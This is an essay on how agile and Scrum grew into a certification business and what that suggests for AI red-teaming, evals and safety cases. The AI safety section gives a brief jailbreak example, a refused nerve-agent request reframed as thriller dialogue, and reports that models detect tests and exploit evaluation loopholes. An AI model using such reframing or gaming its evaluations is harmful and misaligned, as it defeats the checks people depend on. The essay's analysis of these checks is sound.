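# How agile became a certification industry and what that predicts for AI safety practices

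## Agile, AI safety practices and what hollowing out means

Agile is an approach to software development in which teams work in short cycles, stay in close contact with the people who will use the software, and choose their own way of working. Seventeen software practitioners named the approach in 2001 in a short statement of values. A market in courses, certificates and consulting grew around the name, and several of the founders have since complained that the substance was lost.

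A practice hollows out when it keeps its name and outward forms but loses the part that produced its results. The term is narrower than "decline" and does not cover practices that never worked or that people openly abandoned. To show that a practice hollowed out, one has to identify the part that worked and show that it disappeared while the name stayed in use.

AI developers and governments now rely mainly on red-teaming, evaluations and safety cases to judge whether an AI system is safe, and a trade in AI certificates has begun. To judge whether these practices will change as agile did, we need to know what agile originally was and what happened to it.

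### Software development before 2001

In *The New Methodology*, the programmer Martin Fowler (2000) calls the default way of writing software "code and fix", where people start without much of a plan and patch whatever breaks. This works while a system is small, but as it grows, new features become harder to add and bugs harder to remove. To solve this, plan-driven methods borrowed the idea of finishing the drawings before construction starts from civil engineering. A team would write down all the requirements, design the whole system, code it, and then test it. Programmers came to call this sequence the waterfall model, because work flows down from one phase to the next.

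The waterfall model is usually traced to a 1970 paper by the engineer Winston Royce, which neither uses the word "waterfall" nor advises going through the phases just once. Saravanos (2025) points out in *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* that Royce told readers to run the cycle at least twice, with the first pass as a trial version of the product. Adopters kept the diagram but dropped the second pass. The US Department of Defense then wrote the single-pass version into a standard for its contractors. Larman and Basili (2003) report in *Iterative and Incremental Development* that the standard's principal creator later regretted it. He had not heard of the iterative alternative, and the people he consulted had told him the waterfall was excellent.

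That comes close to hollowing out, although Royce's two-pass version had no record of results to lose. It also happened without a certification industry. Larman and Basili suggest the single sequence prevailed because it was easy to explain and gave an illusion of an orderly, measurable process. Both advantages could help a simplified version of almost any practice spread.

The evidence that plan-driven projects did badly is weaker than agile's supporters tend to assume. A famous 1994 report by the Standish Group, a research firm, classed 16% of projects as successful and 31% as outright failures. But Saravanos cites critics who say that the firm had asked executives for stories of failure, which would bias the figures. The alternative, building software in small repeated steps, also predates agile. Larman and Basili trace it back to 1957, and the programmers on Project Mercury, an early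 NASA programme, worked in half-day cycles and wrote tests before the code.

### Snowbird and the Manifesto

By the late 1990s several groups had packaged such ideas into named methods, collectively called "lightweight". Seventeen of their proponents, some of them competitors, met on 11–13 February 2001 at Snowbird, a ski resort in Utah. Few of them liked the label, and they settled on "agile" instead. *History*, the group's own account (Highsmith, 2001), reports that one participant, Alistair Cockburn, had complained before the meeting that "lightweight" suggested "a bunch of skinny, feebleminded lightweight people".

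They also agreed on four values, which they published online in *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001). The signatories cared more about people and how they work together than about processes and tools, and more about having software that works than about documenting it thoroughly. They also put cooperating with the customer ahead of haggling over a contract, and adapting when things change ahead of sticking to a plan. Readers often forget the line underneath, where the signatories say that processes, documents, contracts and plans also have value, but less.

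The things the Agile Manifesto ranked higher are hard to inspect from outside. An auditor can count documents and confirm that a plan exists, but it is much harder to establish whether a team listens to its customer. Processes and tools are also easier to sell, as *Agile at 20* (2021), an essay from the software firm Simple Thread, remarks.

Nobody owned the word "agile", either. Fowler (2006) recalls in *Writing The Agile Manifesto* that the founders had no copyright on it and that, when most of them met again later in 2001, they saw no reason to claim a special say in its future, so no one had the authority to tell a company that its practices were not agile. Some of the founders helped set up a non-profit, the Agile Alliance, to promote agile methods.

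### Scrum and Extreme Programming

Scrum, now the most widely used agile method, is a way to organise a team. Its official definition, Schwaber and Sutherland's *Scrum Guide* (2020), sets out three roles and five events. A Product Owner decides what is worth building and lists it in order, Developers build it, and a Scrum Master helps everyone follow the method. Work proceeds in sprints of a month or less. The sprint is one of the five events and contains the other four: a planning meeting, a 15-minute daily meeting, a review where the team shows its work to stakeholders, and a retrospective on how the team worked. The guide prescribes no programming techniques. Schwaber and Sutherland call the framework "purposefully incomplete" and leave the team to choose its own.

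Extreme Programming (XP) also has short cycles and planning meetings, but it adds engineering techniques, which Ron Jeffries describes in *What is Extreme Programming?* Programmers write all production code in pairs, with each pair at one machine. They add an automated test and then write the code that makes it pass (test-driven development). They keep improving the design of existing code (refactoring), and they merge everybody's work into one running system several times a day (continuous integration), with every test passing each time.

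These techniques depend on each other. A team that delivers something new every two weeks changes its code constantly. The tests show at once whether a change broke anything, and refactoring keeps the code simple enough for the next change. Without the tests, refactoring becomes risky, people do less of it, and each new feature takes longer than the last. Many Scrum teams use these techniques, but a team that uses none of them still follows the Scrum Guide if it holds every scheduled meeting.

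In *Extreme Programming*, Fowler (2013) considers Scrum vulnerable for this reason. He has also admitted to a bias towards XP because he worked on the project where its full set of practices first came together. So the proposed mechanism is plausible, but the claim that the engineering techniques made agile work needs evidence from people less attached to XP.

### Red-teaming, evaluations and safety cases

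Red-teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. The term comes from military war games by way of computer security, and its meaning in AI is still unclear, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In a typical exercise, a tester might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, be refused, and then ask for the same recipe as dialogue in a thriller. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves little because the next tester may be cleverer. CSET nevertheless finds that people often take the fact that a model was red-teamed as an assurance of safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently get harmful behaviour out of the most advanced systems. A red-team report with no findings should therefore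 first raise doubts about the red team.

An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, usually with fixed tasks and a score. To measure an ability, an evaluator might give a model 200 programming problems and count the working solutions. To measure a tendency, the evaluator might leave a password in a file that the model has no permission to use, and count how often the model uses it. The results can affect what companies release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies adding safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

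A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot to the public. Its objective might be that the chatbot gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. It argues that the model lacks most of the necessary knowledge and that a filter blocks the remaining dangerous questions. Its evidence is eval scores and a red-team report on the filter. The scope is this version of the model, on the company's own website, with the filter running. If the company later lets anyone download the model, the filter is gone and the argument no longer holds. The technique was introduced in British nuclear engineering in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that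 engineers in such industries keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service. The developer normally writes the case and is also the party that most wants a favourable conclusion.

### Certificates for people, organisations and products

None of these three practices is a certification, which is a body's formal statement that a person, organisation or product meets a stated standard. (Accreditation is a higher body's approval of the certifier.) But a buyer or minister may well treat a red-team report or safety case as a certificate, which makes the same failures possible. The most worrying failure is the false pass, a report that a requirement is met when it is not.

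A driving licence certifies a person, and it misleads if the test was too easy or the skill has since faded. Certifying people at work has a further problem, because a skilled tester achieves little at a company that allows two days for testing before a launch.

Certification to ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, applies to an organisation. Auditors check that the company has suitable procedures and follows them. They may review the paperwork without seeing how the work is done, or examine only one office out of ten. Even a flawless audit does not establish whether the company's products are any good.

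A safety mark on a kettle certifies a product, and it fails when the kettle sold differs from the one tested. With kettles, that takes fraud or carelessness, but an AI developer can routinely change a model after it has been tested.

Certifications of people, organizations and products are easy to confuse. A consultancy with fifty certified employees is not necessarily certified itself, and neither kind of certification covers the software it delivers.

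### Decoupling, signals and Goodhart's law

Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's paperwork and its work "decoupling". John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, clients and professions expect to see them, and then let daily work run separately. For example, a restaurant might post a cleaning rota that staff initial every Friday whether or not anyone cleaned.

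*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) calls that gap policy-practice decoupling. It distinguishes this from means-ends decoupling, where people follow the policy faithfully but the policy contributes little to the result they want. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, many shops wiped down every basket, although the virus spreads mainly through the air. The two problems need different remedies. A surprise inspection would expose the restaurant, but the shops would pass it, and stricter inspection would only make them clean the baskets more often.

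*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard explanation of why anyone would pay attention to a certificate that teaches nothing. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer, other workers are worth 1, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Schooling of length y takes effort and money worth y/2 from a productive worker and y from the others. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers stay away if 2 − y* < 1, which means y* > 1. Productive workers enrol if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even if the school teaches nothing.

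The sorting depends entirely on the difference in cost between the two groups. If a certificate costs everyone the same amount, both groups want it when the cost is below 1 and neither does when it is above 1, so the employer learns nothing. A long warranty on a washing machine works by the same logic. It is cheap for a maker of reliable machines to offer and ruinous for a maker of bad ones, so buyers can reasonably take it as a sign of reliability.

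In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law. A call centre that rewards short calls, for example, will soon have staff who hang up on difficult customers. Fowler made a similar point about programmers in 2000, drawing on Robert Austin's work. He warned that if a manager's measures leave out anything important, people will improve the measures even where that makes their real work worse. Something like this may already affect AI testing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. In AI, the system being tested can adapt too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests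 from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### Five questions for any check

These ideas turn into five questions that one can put to an agile certificate, a privacy seal or an AI eval alike.

1. Which part of the practice produces its result? Without an answer, nobody can tell a sensible simplification from a hollow one. For XP the leading candidate is automated testing combined with refactoring.
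2. What does the certificate or report measure? It could be attendance, memory, paperwork, conduct or outcomes. A two-day course and a year of supervised work can lead to certificates that look the same on a wall.
3. Who chooses and pays the checker? A company that can shop around has a reason to prefer a lenient checker, and checkers know this.
4. Does anyone learn whether the outcome was good, and how soon? A programmer with a failing test knows within minutes. A company guarding against a rare catastrophe may go for years without learning whether its safeguards worked or whether nobody had seriously tried to get past them.
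5. Who can refuse a pass? Schwaber and Sutherland forbid a Scrum team to release work that misses its "Definition of Done", which is a real power of refusal, although the team itself writes the definition where its organisation has none. Over the word "agile" nobody has any such power.

The history of agile alone is weak evidence for predictions about AI. It is a single case, and people cite it because it seems to have gone badly. A practice that spread, acquired certificates and stayed sound would attract fewer essays. People also disagree about how far agile has declined. The settings differ too, since customers notice a faulty web shop within days, while a flaw in an AI safeguard may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Fowler himself is "very wary" of reasoning by analogy because, he argues, a bad analogy with building bridges led software into plan-driven methods.

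Other fields are useful comparisons because conditions that are fixed in agile, such as who pays for checks and who can refuse approval, vary among them. Websites paid the organisations that vouched for their privacy policies. Technology companies hire the accountants who report on their security. In aviation, investigators look into crashes and regulators can ground an aircraft. If checks hollowed out in all of these fields, regardless of who paid and who could refuse, the problem would probably be formal checking itself. If they held up where failures came to light quickly or where a regulator could refuse approval, then agile's trouble had more to do with lacking those conditions than with certificates. A few hand-picked cases cannot show how often practices hollow out, but they can show which arrangements came before which failures.

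## The two-day ScrumMaster certificate

The Certified ScrumMaster (CSM) is an entry-level certificate in Scrum. Candidates take a two-day course and, since late 2009, have also taken a short online test. Ken Schwaber, who created Scrum with Jeff Sutherland, described the certificate's history in a March 2010 letter to trainers and partners. His organisation Scrum.org publishes an excerpt in *About Scrum.org*.

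Schwaber and Martin Fowler were flying home to Boston from a conference in Calgary, dismayed that so many of their customers had misunderstood agile and Scrum. They decided that people needed instruction and even certification. Schwaber wrote a two-day course and first taught it in Chicago in 2002. "I certified the attendees as just that – attendees", he writes, and he listed their names on his website.

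That claim was modest and accurate. The title "Certified ScrumMaster" suggested more, and a recruiter who saw it on a CV could easily miss that the course ended without an exam. InfoQ's *Training / Certification Content*, a news site's digest of the later debate, quotes one critic's summary: "Pay the tuition, sit through a couple days of class, and you're in".

The certificate now belongs to the Scrum Alliance, a non-profit. According to Cloudwards, Schwaber started the organization with Esther Derby and Mike Cohn. The Scrum Alliance dates its founding to 2001, a year before the Chicago course, but its tax filings give 2006 as the year of formation. It licenses trainers, who teach the course and submit their students for certification. By August 2010 more than 70,000 people held the certificate, according to InfoQ's *Interview with Ken Schwaber, Part1* (2010). Some years later, in *An open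 letter*, the XP pioneer Ron Jeffries exclaimed at the number of ScrumMasters, which he put at a million.

The Agile Alliance, a non-profit that some of the Manifesto's founders helped set up, objected early. InfoQ's *The Agile Alliance Takes an Official Position on Certification* (2007) reported that employers were turning to certified people because they believed them better qualified. The board advised employers to trust only certificates that test skill and are hard to get, and never to require one. The Agile Alliance (2010) restated this position and argued that people acquire a skill by doing it badly, recovering and trying again, mostly on real projects. To vouch for that skill, somebody who already has it must watch or question the candidate closely, which is expensive. The board named the CSM as an example of a certificate that covers knowledge and is easy to get. If the board is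 right about the cost, employers can learn little about skill from a certificate that is cheap enough to sell by the hundred thousand.

### Schwaber's break with the Scrum Alliance

By early 2009, Schwaber writes, more organisations used agile processes than waterfall ones, and 84% of the agile organisations used Scrum. But fewer than half of those Scrum users built their software in increments, which he calls the heartbeat of Scrum. By those figures, under 42% of agile organisations both used Scrum and built incrementally. At the time, Fowler was calling the same problem "Flaccid Scrum".

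Schwaber gives no source for these figures, and they do not distinguish teams with a certified ScrumMaster from teams without one, so they cannot show whether the course helped. In a farewell note of autumn 2009, he put the share using Scrum at 86% and recalled predicting, five years earlier, that only a quarter of the organisations taking up Scrum would fully benefit.

He proposed three remedies while he still chaired the Scrum Alliance:

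- A course for programmers. Most Scrum teachers were not working developers and could not teach techniques such as test-driven development, so he planned a course with Microsoft and two training firms.
- An agreed definition of Scrum, with a way to measure whether people understood it. He and Sutherland compiled the Scrum Guide for this purpose.
- Better and more consistent teaching. Trainers disagreed about basics, including what counts as "done". He wanted to improve their materials, have students rate them, and require a formal assessment before anybody received a certificate.

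Trainers had reasons to resist. Many could not have taught the programming course, ratings would expose the weak ones, and customers who had paid for a certificate might now fail to get it. Schwaber admits he overlooked this. In passages that the blog post *Fracture Within the Scrum Community* quotes but Scrum.org's excerpt omits, he writes that the board unanimously asked him to resign in August 2009 because it saw his mission as a threat to the trainers' business. He adds that the board then cancelled, re-announced and finally introduced a test that measured nothing meaningful.

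Documents from the time support part of this account. Agile Tips' *A new direction for the Scrum Alliance* (2009) reproduces the board's announcement that Schwaber had resigned on 15 September. In it, the board thanks him for his leadership and does not mention a quarrel. The same source reproduces a notice that the test would start on 1 October, reversing a postponement the Alliance had announced earlier in September.

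Schwaber describes his whole history with Scrum as a contest between "the desire to do the right thing, and the desire to make money". His opponents thought he was the one putting money first. Tobias Mayer, who became the Alliance's creative director after Schwaber left, told InfoQ (2010) that Schwaber had run it oppressively. Mayer thought the planned Microsoft partnership was turning the Alliance into "a money-making machine for a select few". He soon quit as well and attacked the board's integrity. InfoQ's *Scrum Alliance Directors Resign* (2016) reports that two more directors, Steve Denning and Stephen Forte, resigned that year over a new direction they considered inconsistent with the Agile Manifesto. All four left after disputes, so they are not neutral witnesses, and they did not all want the same thing.

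Schwaber founded Scrum.org in autumn 2009, and it too sells courses and issues certificates. He blamed the ScrumMaster certificate's failure on the trainers' financial interests and the lack of a serious test, and he thought a new organisation could fix both. The Agile Alliance's objection applies to any test of knowledge, however strict, so it applies to Scrum.org's certificates too.

### Where the money goes

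Jeffries taught the CSM course for years as a certified trainer. In *Certifiers Gonna Cert*, he explains the scheme's design by first asking who the Scrum Alliance's customers are. Employers usually pay the trainer for the course, and the trainer pays the Alliance for the right to teach it, plus a fee for each student. The trainers are therefore the direct customers, and anyone running the Alliance has to keep hundreds of them happy. The programmers who will work with the new ScrumMaster pay nobody and have no say. Jeffries had also seen the idea of the certificate attributed to Schwaber, who "was looking for something to sell" as part of spreading Scrum. This account is less flattering than the story of the flight from Calgary, but both could be true.

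The certifying organisations receive a fixed fee per certificate, so their income depends mainly on how many they issue. In a later essay, Jeffries observes that course prices had fallen as more trainers entered the market, and that this would hardly affect those organisations. A trainer who teaches badly but fills the course is worth as much to them as one who teaches well, at least until people hear about the bad teaching.

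By a rough estimate, most of the money from a CSM course goes to the trainer. Open Exam Prep, a site for exam candidates, puts the price of a course at $1,000 to $2,500. Scrum Alliance's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 7,200 live courses and more than 100,000 credentials for the year, or roughly 14 per course (fewer, if many people earned theirs by studying online alone). Fourteen students at $1,000 bring in $14,000. Around 2010 the Alliance charged $50 for a certificate, according to Jeffries in *Scrum Alliance*. At that fee it would receive $700 of the $14,000, or 5%, though the current fee may well be higher. The trainer keeps the rest but has to pay for the licence, the room and any travel.

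This is why multiplying the number of holders by the price of a course greatly overstates the Alliance's revenue. Open Exam Prep counts more than 1.5 million CSM holders, who at $1,000 each would have paid $1.5 billion. The revenue in the tax filings in ProPublica's *Scrum Alliance Inc* adds up to about $157 million from 2010 to 2022, roughly a tenth of that. The number of holders is also uncertain. The Alliance reports a "community" of nearly 1.5 million people on one page and nearly 1.8 million in its annual report, and either figure may include people who hold no current certificate.

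Scrum Alliance is nevertheless a substantial business. Its revenue rose from $3.4 million in 2010 to $21.0 million in 2021, then slipped to $19.0 million in 2022. Its *2022 Form 990*, the return that American non-profits file with the tax authorities, attributes $17.7 million of that year's revenue to education and $1.2 million to events. The Alliance spent $12.3 million and kept the other $6.7 million.

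Part of the education revenue comes from renewals. In July 2026, Scrum Alliance's *Cost to renew certifications and membership* listed renewal fees of $100 for an entry-level certificate, $175 for an advanced one and $250 for a professional one. A CSM lasts two years, and holders must also collect 20 "education units" to renew, which they can do by reading articles or watching videos, according to a cost guide in the Miami Herald. Anyone who takes another of the Alliance's certification courses renews without paying the fee. This encourages people to earn higher-level certificates, which cost more to renew. Someone who stays at the entry level for ten years pays for four renewals, or $400, while four renewals at the professional level cost $1,000.

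Most holders evidently do not keep paying. A million people renewing every two years at $100 would bring in $50 million a year, more than twice the Alliance's entire revenue. Those who do pay seem to pay for two years at once. At the end of 2022 the Alliance held $17.5 million in deferred revenue, or payments for services it had not yet provided. That is very close to one year of education revenue, about what the Alliance would hold if all its customers paid two years ahead at a steady rate.

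Employers sustain the demand for certificates. A recruiter with 200 applications can filter them by certificate in seconds, so having one helps job-seekers even if they learned nothing on the course. The Alliance's 2025 report cites a survey in which 55% of organisations said they paid certified professionals more. The Alliance has a reason to publicise this figure because it sells certificates, but job-seekers may still believe it.

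Revenue seems to have stopped growing. Summaries of later tax filings put it at $20.9 million for 2023 (Lucido Data) and $20.7 million for 2024 (Impala's *Scrum Alliance Inc*), about the same as in 2021. Perhaps for this reason, in 2025 the Alliance launched 14 short courses with "microcredentials", invited other companies to resell its courses, and offered commission to people who refer buyers.

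Certificates that are hard to earn fit this business less well. Jeffries notes that coaches had to work hard for the Alliance's coaching certificate and, as far as he knew, paid the Alliance none of their later coaching income. Coaches earned that certificate through an application and review, and the Alliance has since moved to replace it with a path built on courses. Some coaches petitioned against the change. The Alliance replied in *Update from Scrum Alliance*, arguing that introductory courses will help more people understand what a coach does and start towards becoming one. That may be right, and the new path also gives the Alliance more to sell. More than twenty years after the first course, the Alliance is also seeking outside accreditation, beginning with a new coaching certificate.

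### What the exams test

The Scrum Alliance and Scrum.org set similar entry-level exams, but only the Alliance requires a course. Bancroft-Connors, in *Scrum Exam Study Guide*, tells the Alliance's candidates that they must attend the two-day course before they can take the test. Scrum.org lets anyone take its test, the Professional Scrum Master I (PSM I), however they learned the material.

| | Certified ScrumMaster | Professional Scrum Master I |
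|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Scrum Alliance | Scrum.org |
| Course | Compulsory, two days | Optional |
| Questions | 50 | About 80 |
| Time allowed | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Pass mark | 74% | 85% |

The CSM test is hard to fail. According to Scrum Alliance's *What to expect from the Certified ScrumMaster CSM test*, candidates get two free attempts within 90 days and can then retake it for $25 each time until they pass. They may also consult their notes, according to the Miami Herald's guide. In Agile Pain Relief's *The Complete Guide to CSM Certification*, one training firm reports certifying more than 8,000 people in 13 years without anyone needing a third attempt. The firm has an interest in that figure, which would also leave out people who gave up after failing, but it probably wouldn't advertise the figure if failure were common.

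Scrum Alliance's *Can I retake the CSM test if I score poorly* states that only the candidate sees the score. Employers therefore cannot tell a bare pass from a perfect score, and trainers do not learn which students misunderstood the lesson. Mountain Goat Software, a large training company, teaches classes for the CSM, the product owner certificate and the advanced versions of both, but only the CSM class has an exam, according to the company's *General Questions*.

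According to Open Exam Prep, 82% of the CSM test covers the Scrum team, the ScrumMaster's role, the events and the "artifacts" (such as the list of planned work), all as defined in the Scrum Guide. Someone who has learned these definitions knows that the daily meeting lasts 15 minutes, but may not know what to do when two developers stop speaking to each other. PSM I draws on the same guide but is harder to pass, so it tests the same knowledge better. Scrum.org's Dave West argues in *What is that agile certification really worth?* (2017) that any agile certificate without hands-on training or testing does harm. PSM I requires no course and consists of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so it doesn't seem to meet West's standard.

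In Spence's model of signalling, a certificate separates strong candidates from weak ones only if it is harder or more expensive for the weak ones to get. Good and poor ScrumMasters alike spend two days on the CSM and will almost certainly pass, and their employers often pay for it. The certificate may still identify people who are interested in Scrum, and the Agile Alliance accepted it as possible evidence of "good faith, useful knowledge, and a desire to learn".

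### Language models take the test

In July 2026 two overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at the Federal University of Campina Grande in Brazil, published studies of how well language models answer questions in the style of the PSM I exam. Both studies used the same 993 practice questions from a commercial preparation course that one of the researchers teaches. None of the questions comes from the live exam.

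Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, tested three models with three prompts. One gave the question alone, one asked the model to reason briefly first, and one told it to justify its answer from the Scrum Guide. They ran every combination five times and gave no partial credit on questions with several right answers. With the best prompt for each model, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.5%, GPT-5 mini 92.4% and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 90.7%. All three beat the 85% pass mark with every prompt, and no score varied by more than 1.6 percentage points between runs.

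*Prompting GPT-5 on Scrum Certification Questions* (Perkusich, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) tested the full-sized GPT-5 on the same questions in the same three ways. The model scored 87.9%, 88.6% and 89.1%, with partial credit allowed. GPT-5 mini scored higher under stricter marking, which suggests that details of the set-up can shift a score by several points. The ranking of the models therefore deserves little weight. The questions had also circulated among thousands of learners, so some may have been in the models' training data.

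All three of Vilar and colleagues' models accepted the statement that the Product Owner is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders. The answer key marks this false because the 2020 Scrum Guide gives the job to the whole team. The models also accepted that the Product Backlog "might" commit to a Product Goal, which is false because the guide makes the commitment mandatory. Vilar and colleagues point out that exam writers use words like "main" and "only" to catch experienced professionals who answer from practice. For candidates near the pass mark, the result may depend more on how carefully they read the guide than on their ability to help a team.

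A language model can pass the exam without having worked in a Scrum team, so passing does not require experience. The exam may still be useful for people, since a human who passes has probably at least read the guide. Neither study measured whether people with higher scores make better ScrumMasters.

Cheating is the more immediate problem. A candidate who takes the test at home can paste the questions into a chatbot, which makes passing about as easy for someone who knows nothing as for someone who has studied. Scrum.org probably has more to lose from this than the Scrum Alliance. A CSM holder has at least attended two days of teaching, and the test was never very hard to pass. PSM I requires only the test, so if candidates can take it unsupervised, the certificate may soon be weak evidence that its holder knows Scrum. Perkusich and colleagues urge exam providers to stay vigilant.

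### The case for the courses

Several of the certificate's critics think well of the course. The Agile Alliance's board told employers to disregard the CSM as evidence of skill, but in the same statement it called such courses good and said attendees got their money's worth. Schwaber writes that in his consulting work he could see how much better people used Scrum after taking his class. He was judging his own teaching, without a comparison group, and companies that pay for training may be keener on Scrum to begin with. Still, he based his judgment on watching real teams at work, which an exam doesn't involve.

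The courses also gave a very large number of people a common vocabulary. A tester who moves from a bank to a games studio can expect "sprint" and "retrospective" to mean much the same in both places, so less needs explaining. But Schwaber had found that even the trainers differed on the definition of "done", the most important word.

Around 2010 Jeffries defended the certificate as a way to draw people towards ideas worth knowing. He thought the trainers included some of the best people he had ever worked with, and that anyone who believed a few days of training gave people an "all-powerful 'certification'" was not paying attention. He wanted the Alliance to drop the word "certified" mainly because the quarrel over it was dividing the agile movement.

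About a decade later he had changed his mind about the harm, and argued that each new ScrumMaster tends to make life worse for a handful of programmers, who face new expectations and pressure without a chance to learn the techniques they need to cope. He had always taught those techniques in his own CSM courses, but the scheme did not require trainers to do so, and separate training for developers never became common. In the last figures he had, there were about 100 Certified ScrumMasters for every Certified Scrum Developer.

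## Enterprise frameworks, consultancies and the Project Management Institute

Trainers mostly sold the ScrumMaster certificate to one person or one team at a time. A larger market opened in the 2010s, when executives began to buy agile for whole companies. An executive choosing a method for 5,000 employees worries about when the product will ship, who is accountable for it, how the budget works, and what happens to the existing managers. Scrum describes a single team of about ten people and doesn't address most of these concerns.

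Early agile was also hostile to many of those managers. Posner (2022), in *Agile and the Long Crisis of Software*, quotes a developer who recalled that Schwaber was explicit about his goal "to get rid of all project managers". Posner argues that most large companies would not give up that much control until the 2010s. By then, fast internet connections let them release software as often as they liked, and they were competing with start-ups that already did. Posner cites a consultancy's finding that more than half of development teams called themselves agile between 2012 and 2015.

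Suppliers had a reason to build their products around organisation charts, training schedules and calendars of planning meetings, because executives can judge these more easily than a team's automated tests.

### The Scaled Agile Framework

The best-known product for this buyer is the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe). Its creator, Dean Leffingwell, had been a vice-president of Rational Software, which sold development tools and a detailed process to go with them. In *A Decade in SAFe Adaptation*, Scaled Agile, the company he co-founded, traces the framework to a diagram called the "Big Picture", printed inside the front cover of his 2011 book *Agile Software Requirements*. Scaled Agile (2012) announced SAFe at the Agile Alliance's annual conference.

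SAFe has several levels. At the bottom, teams use Scrum or a similar method in two-week iterations (*SAFe Scaled Agile Framework summary and detailed historical timeline*, 2026). Above them is the Agile Release Train, a "team of teams" of roughly 50 to 125 people who plan and deliver together. At the portfolio level, executives decide which lines of work to fund. Very large products have an extra level that coordinates several trains.

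Every 8 to 12 weeks the whole train meets for two days of planning. On the first day, executives and product managers explain their priorities. The teams then draft plans for the coming iterations and mark on a shared board wherever one team needs something from another. Managers review the drafts that evening and cut or move work that will not fit. On the second day the teams revise their plans, discuss the risks, and hold up one to five fingers to show how confident they are. If the vote is low, they rework the plan.

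The Scrum Guide defines three roles, and none of them is "manager". In SAFe, a middle manager could become a Release Train Engineer, who runs events for a group of teams, or move into product management, architecture or portfolio management. An executive can therefore adopt SAFe without first dismissing the managers who have to introduce it. This may be an advantage, since managers who expect to lose their jobs can quietly obstruct almost any reform. Keeping these roles is also why critics, including Schwaber, consider SAFe too hierarchical. Some say it allows companies to call themselves agile while keeping their old processes.

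Unlike Scrum, SAFe includes engineering techniques. *Welcome to Scaled Agile Framework 6.0!* (Leffingwell, 2023) lists seven "core competencies". One covers teamwork and sound technical practice, and most of the others concern leadership, funding, organisation and learning. However, a company can hold every SAFe planning event and still neglect the engineering techniques.

### Why many teams need coordination

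Suppose a bank wants customers to be able to freeze a lost card from their phones. The app team needs a new service from the card-systems team, which needs the fraud team to agree on the rules. If each team plans alone, the app team may discover in week five that the card-systems team has no time until autumn. Two days of joint planning would probably reveal this at the start. For a train of 100 people, that takes 200 working days a quarter, or about 3% of everyone's time, which is worthwhile if it prevents a few such delays.

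The problem grows quickly with size, because *n* teams form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might depend on each other. That is 45 pairs for ten teams and 4,950 for a hundred. Self-organising teams can sort out 45 possible dependencies informally, but they are unlikely to manage 4,950 that way.

Teams also need someone to decide what they are building. Posner once worked beside a library's agile developers. They met every morning, tracked their speed on a chart and worked hard, but made little progress because nobody knew what the finished project should look like or what it was for. Posner acknowledges that the library's own dysfunction may have been to blame, but better sprints would not have fixed it.

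Some industries also need documented processes. A carmaker, for example, has to be able to show an assessor how it developed its braking software. Scaled Agile (2026) describes a version of SAFe, built by the consultant Peter Pedross, that maps the framework to safety and quality standards for cars and medical devices. The company names Porsche and Mercedes among the organisations that rely on his work.

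These are good arguments for some form of coordination. They do not establish that SAFe coordinates teams better than lighter approaches do.

### What Scaled Agile sells

Scaled Agile sells certificates in three tiers, and holders must renew them every year. The fees below come from its current price list, and the course lengths come from its *SAFe Practitioner (SP) Certification and Membership Benefits* (2025) and *Get SAFe Certified*. The 2025 document sets no prerequisites for team members.

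| Tier | Example | Course | Renewal per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | SAFe Practitioner | 2 days | $195 |
| Advanced | SAFe for Architects | 3 days | $295 |
| Expert | SAFe Practice Consultant | 4 days | $995 |

Over ten years, renewals cost a SAFe Practitioner $1,755 and a SAFe Practice Consultant $8,955, compared with $400 for a ScrumMaster. The higher fee gives consultants a substantial benefit, since it maintains their right to teach SAFe courses. Of the 17 foundational and advanced certificates on the price list, only Agile Software Engineer is specifically for people who write code.

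An executive who decides to launch a release train can send 100 people on a course, about seven times the average Scrum Alliance class. If a company had 5,000 employees with foundational certificates and renewed them all, it would pay $975,000 a year, though many companies presumably let some lapse. Scaled Agile has more than 500 partner firms, which sell advice, training, coaching and software, so a consultancy that persuades a client to adopt SAFe can also sell that client the help it will need.

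Scaled Agile announced in February 2018 that it had trained 200,000 people (Scaled Agile, 2018). Leffingwell put the total at more than a million in 2023, and the company claimed more than two million in April 2026.

Scaled Agile's count of organisations has hardly moved. When the company announced its first million trainees, it said that over 20,000 enterprises had people trained in SAFe. At two million trainees, the figure was still "more than 20,000". Either nearly all the growth came from existing customers or the company stopped updating the number. The description has also changed. *AI-Native SAFe Session 6* says that more than 20,000 organisations "have adopted" the framework. A bank with two certified employees among its 50,000 staff has people trained in SAFe, but on any ordinary reading it has not adopted SAFe. Leffingwell's statement that 70% of Fortune 100 companies have certified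 SAFe professionals on site likewise doesn't show that those companies have adopted the framework.

Leffingwell also reports typical gains of 20–50% in productivity and 25–75% in quality. He takes these figures from customer stories, which are unlikely to include companies that tried SAFe and gave up.

### From project managers' rival to their institute

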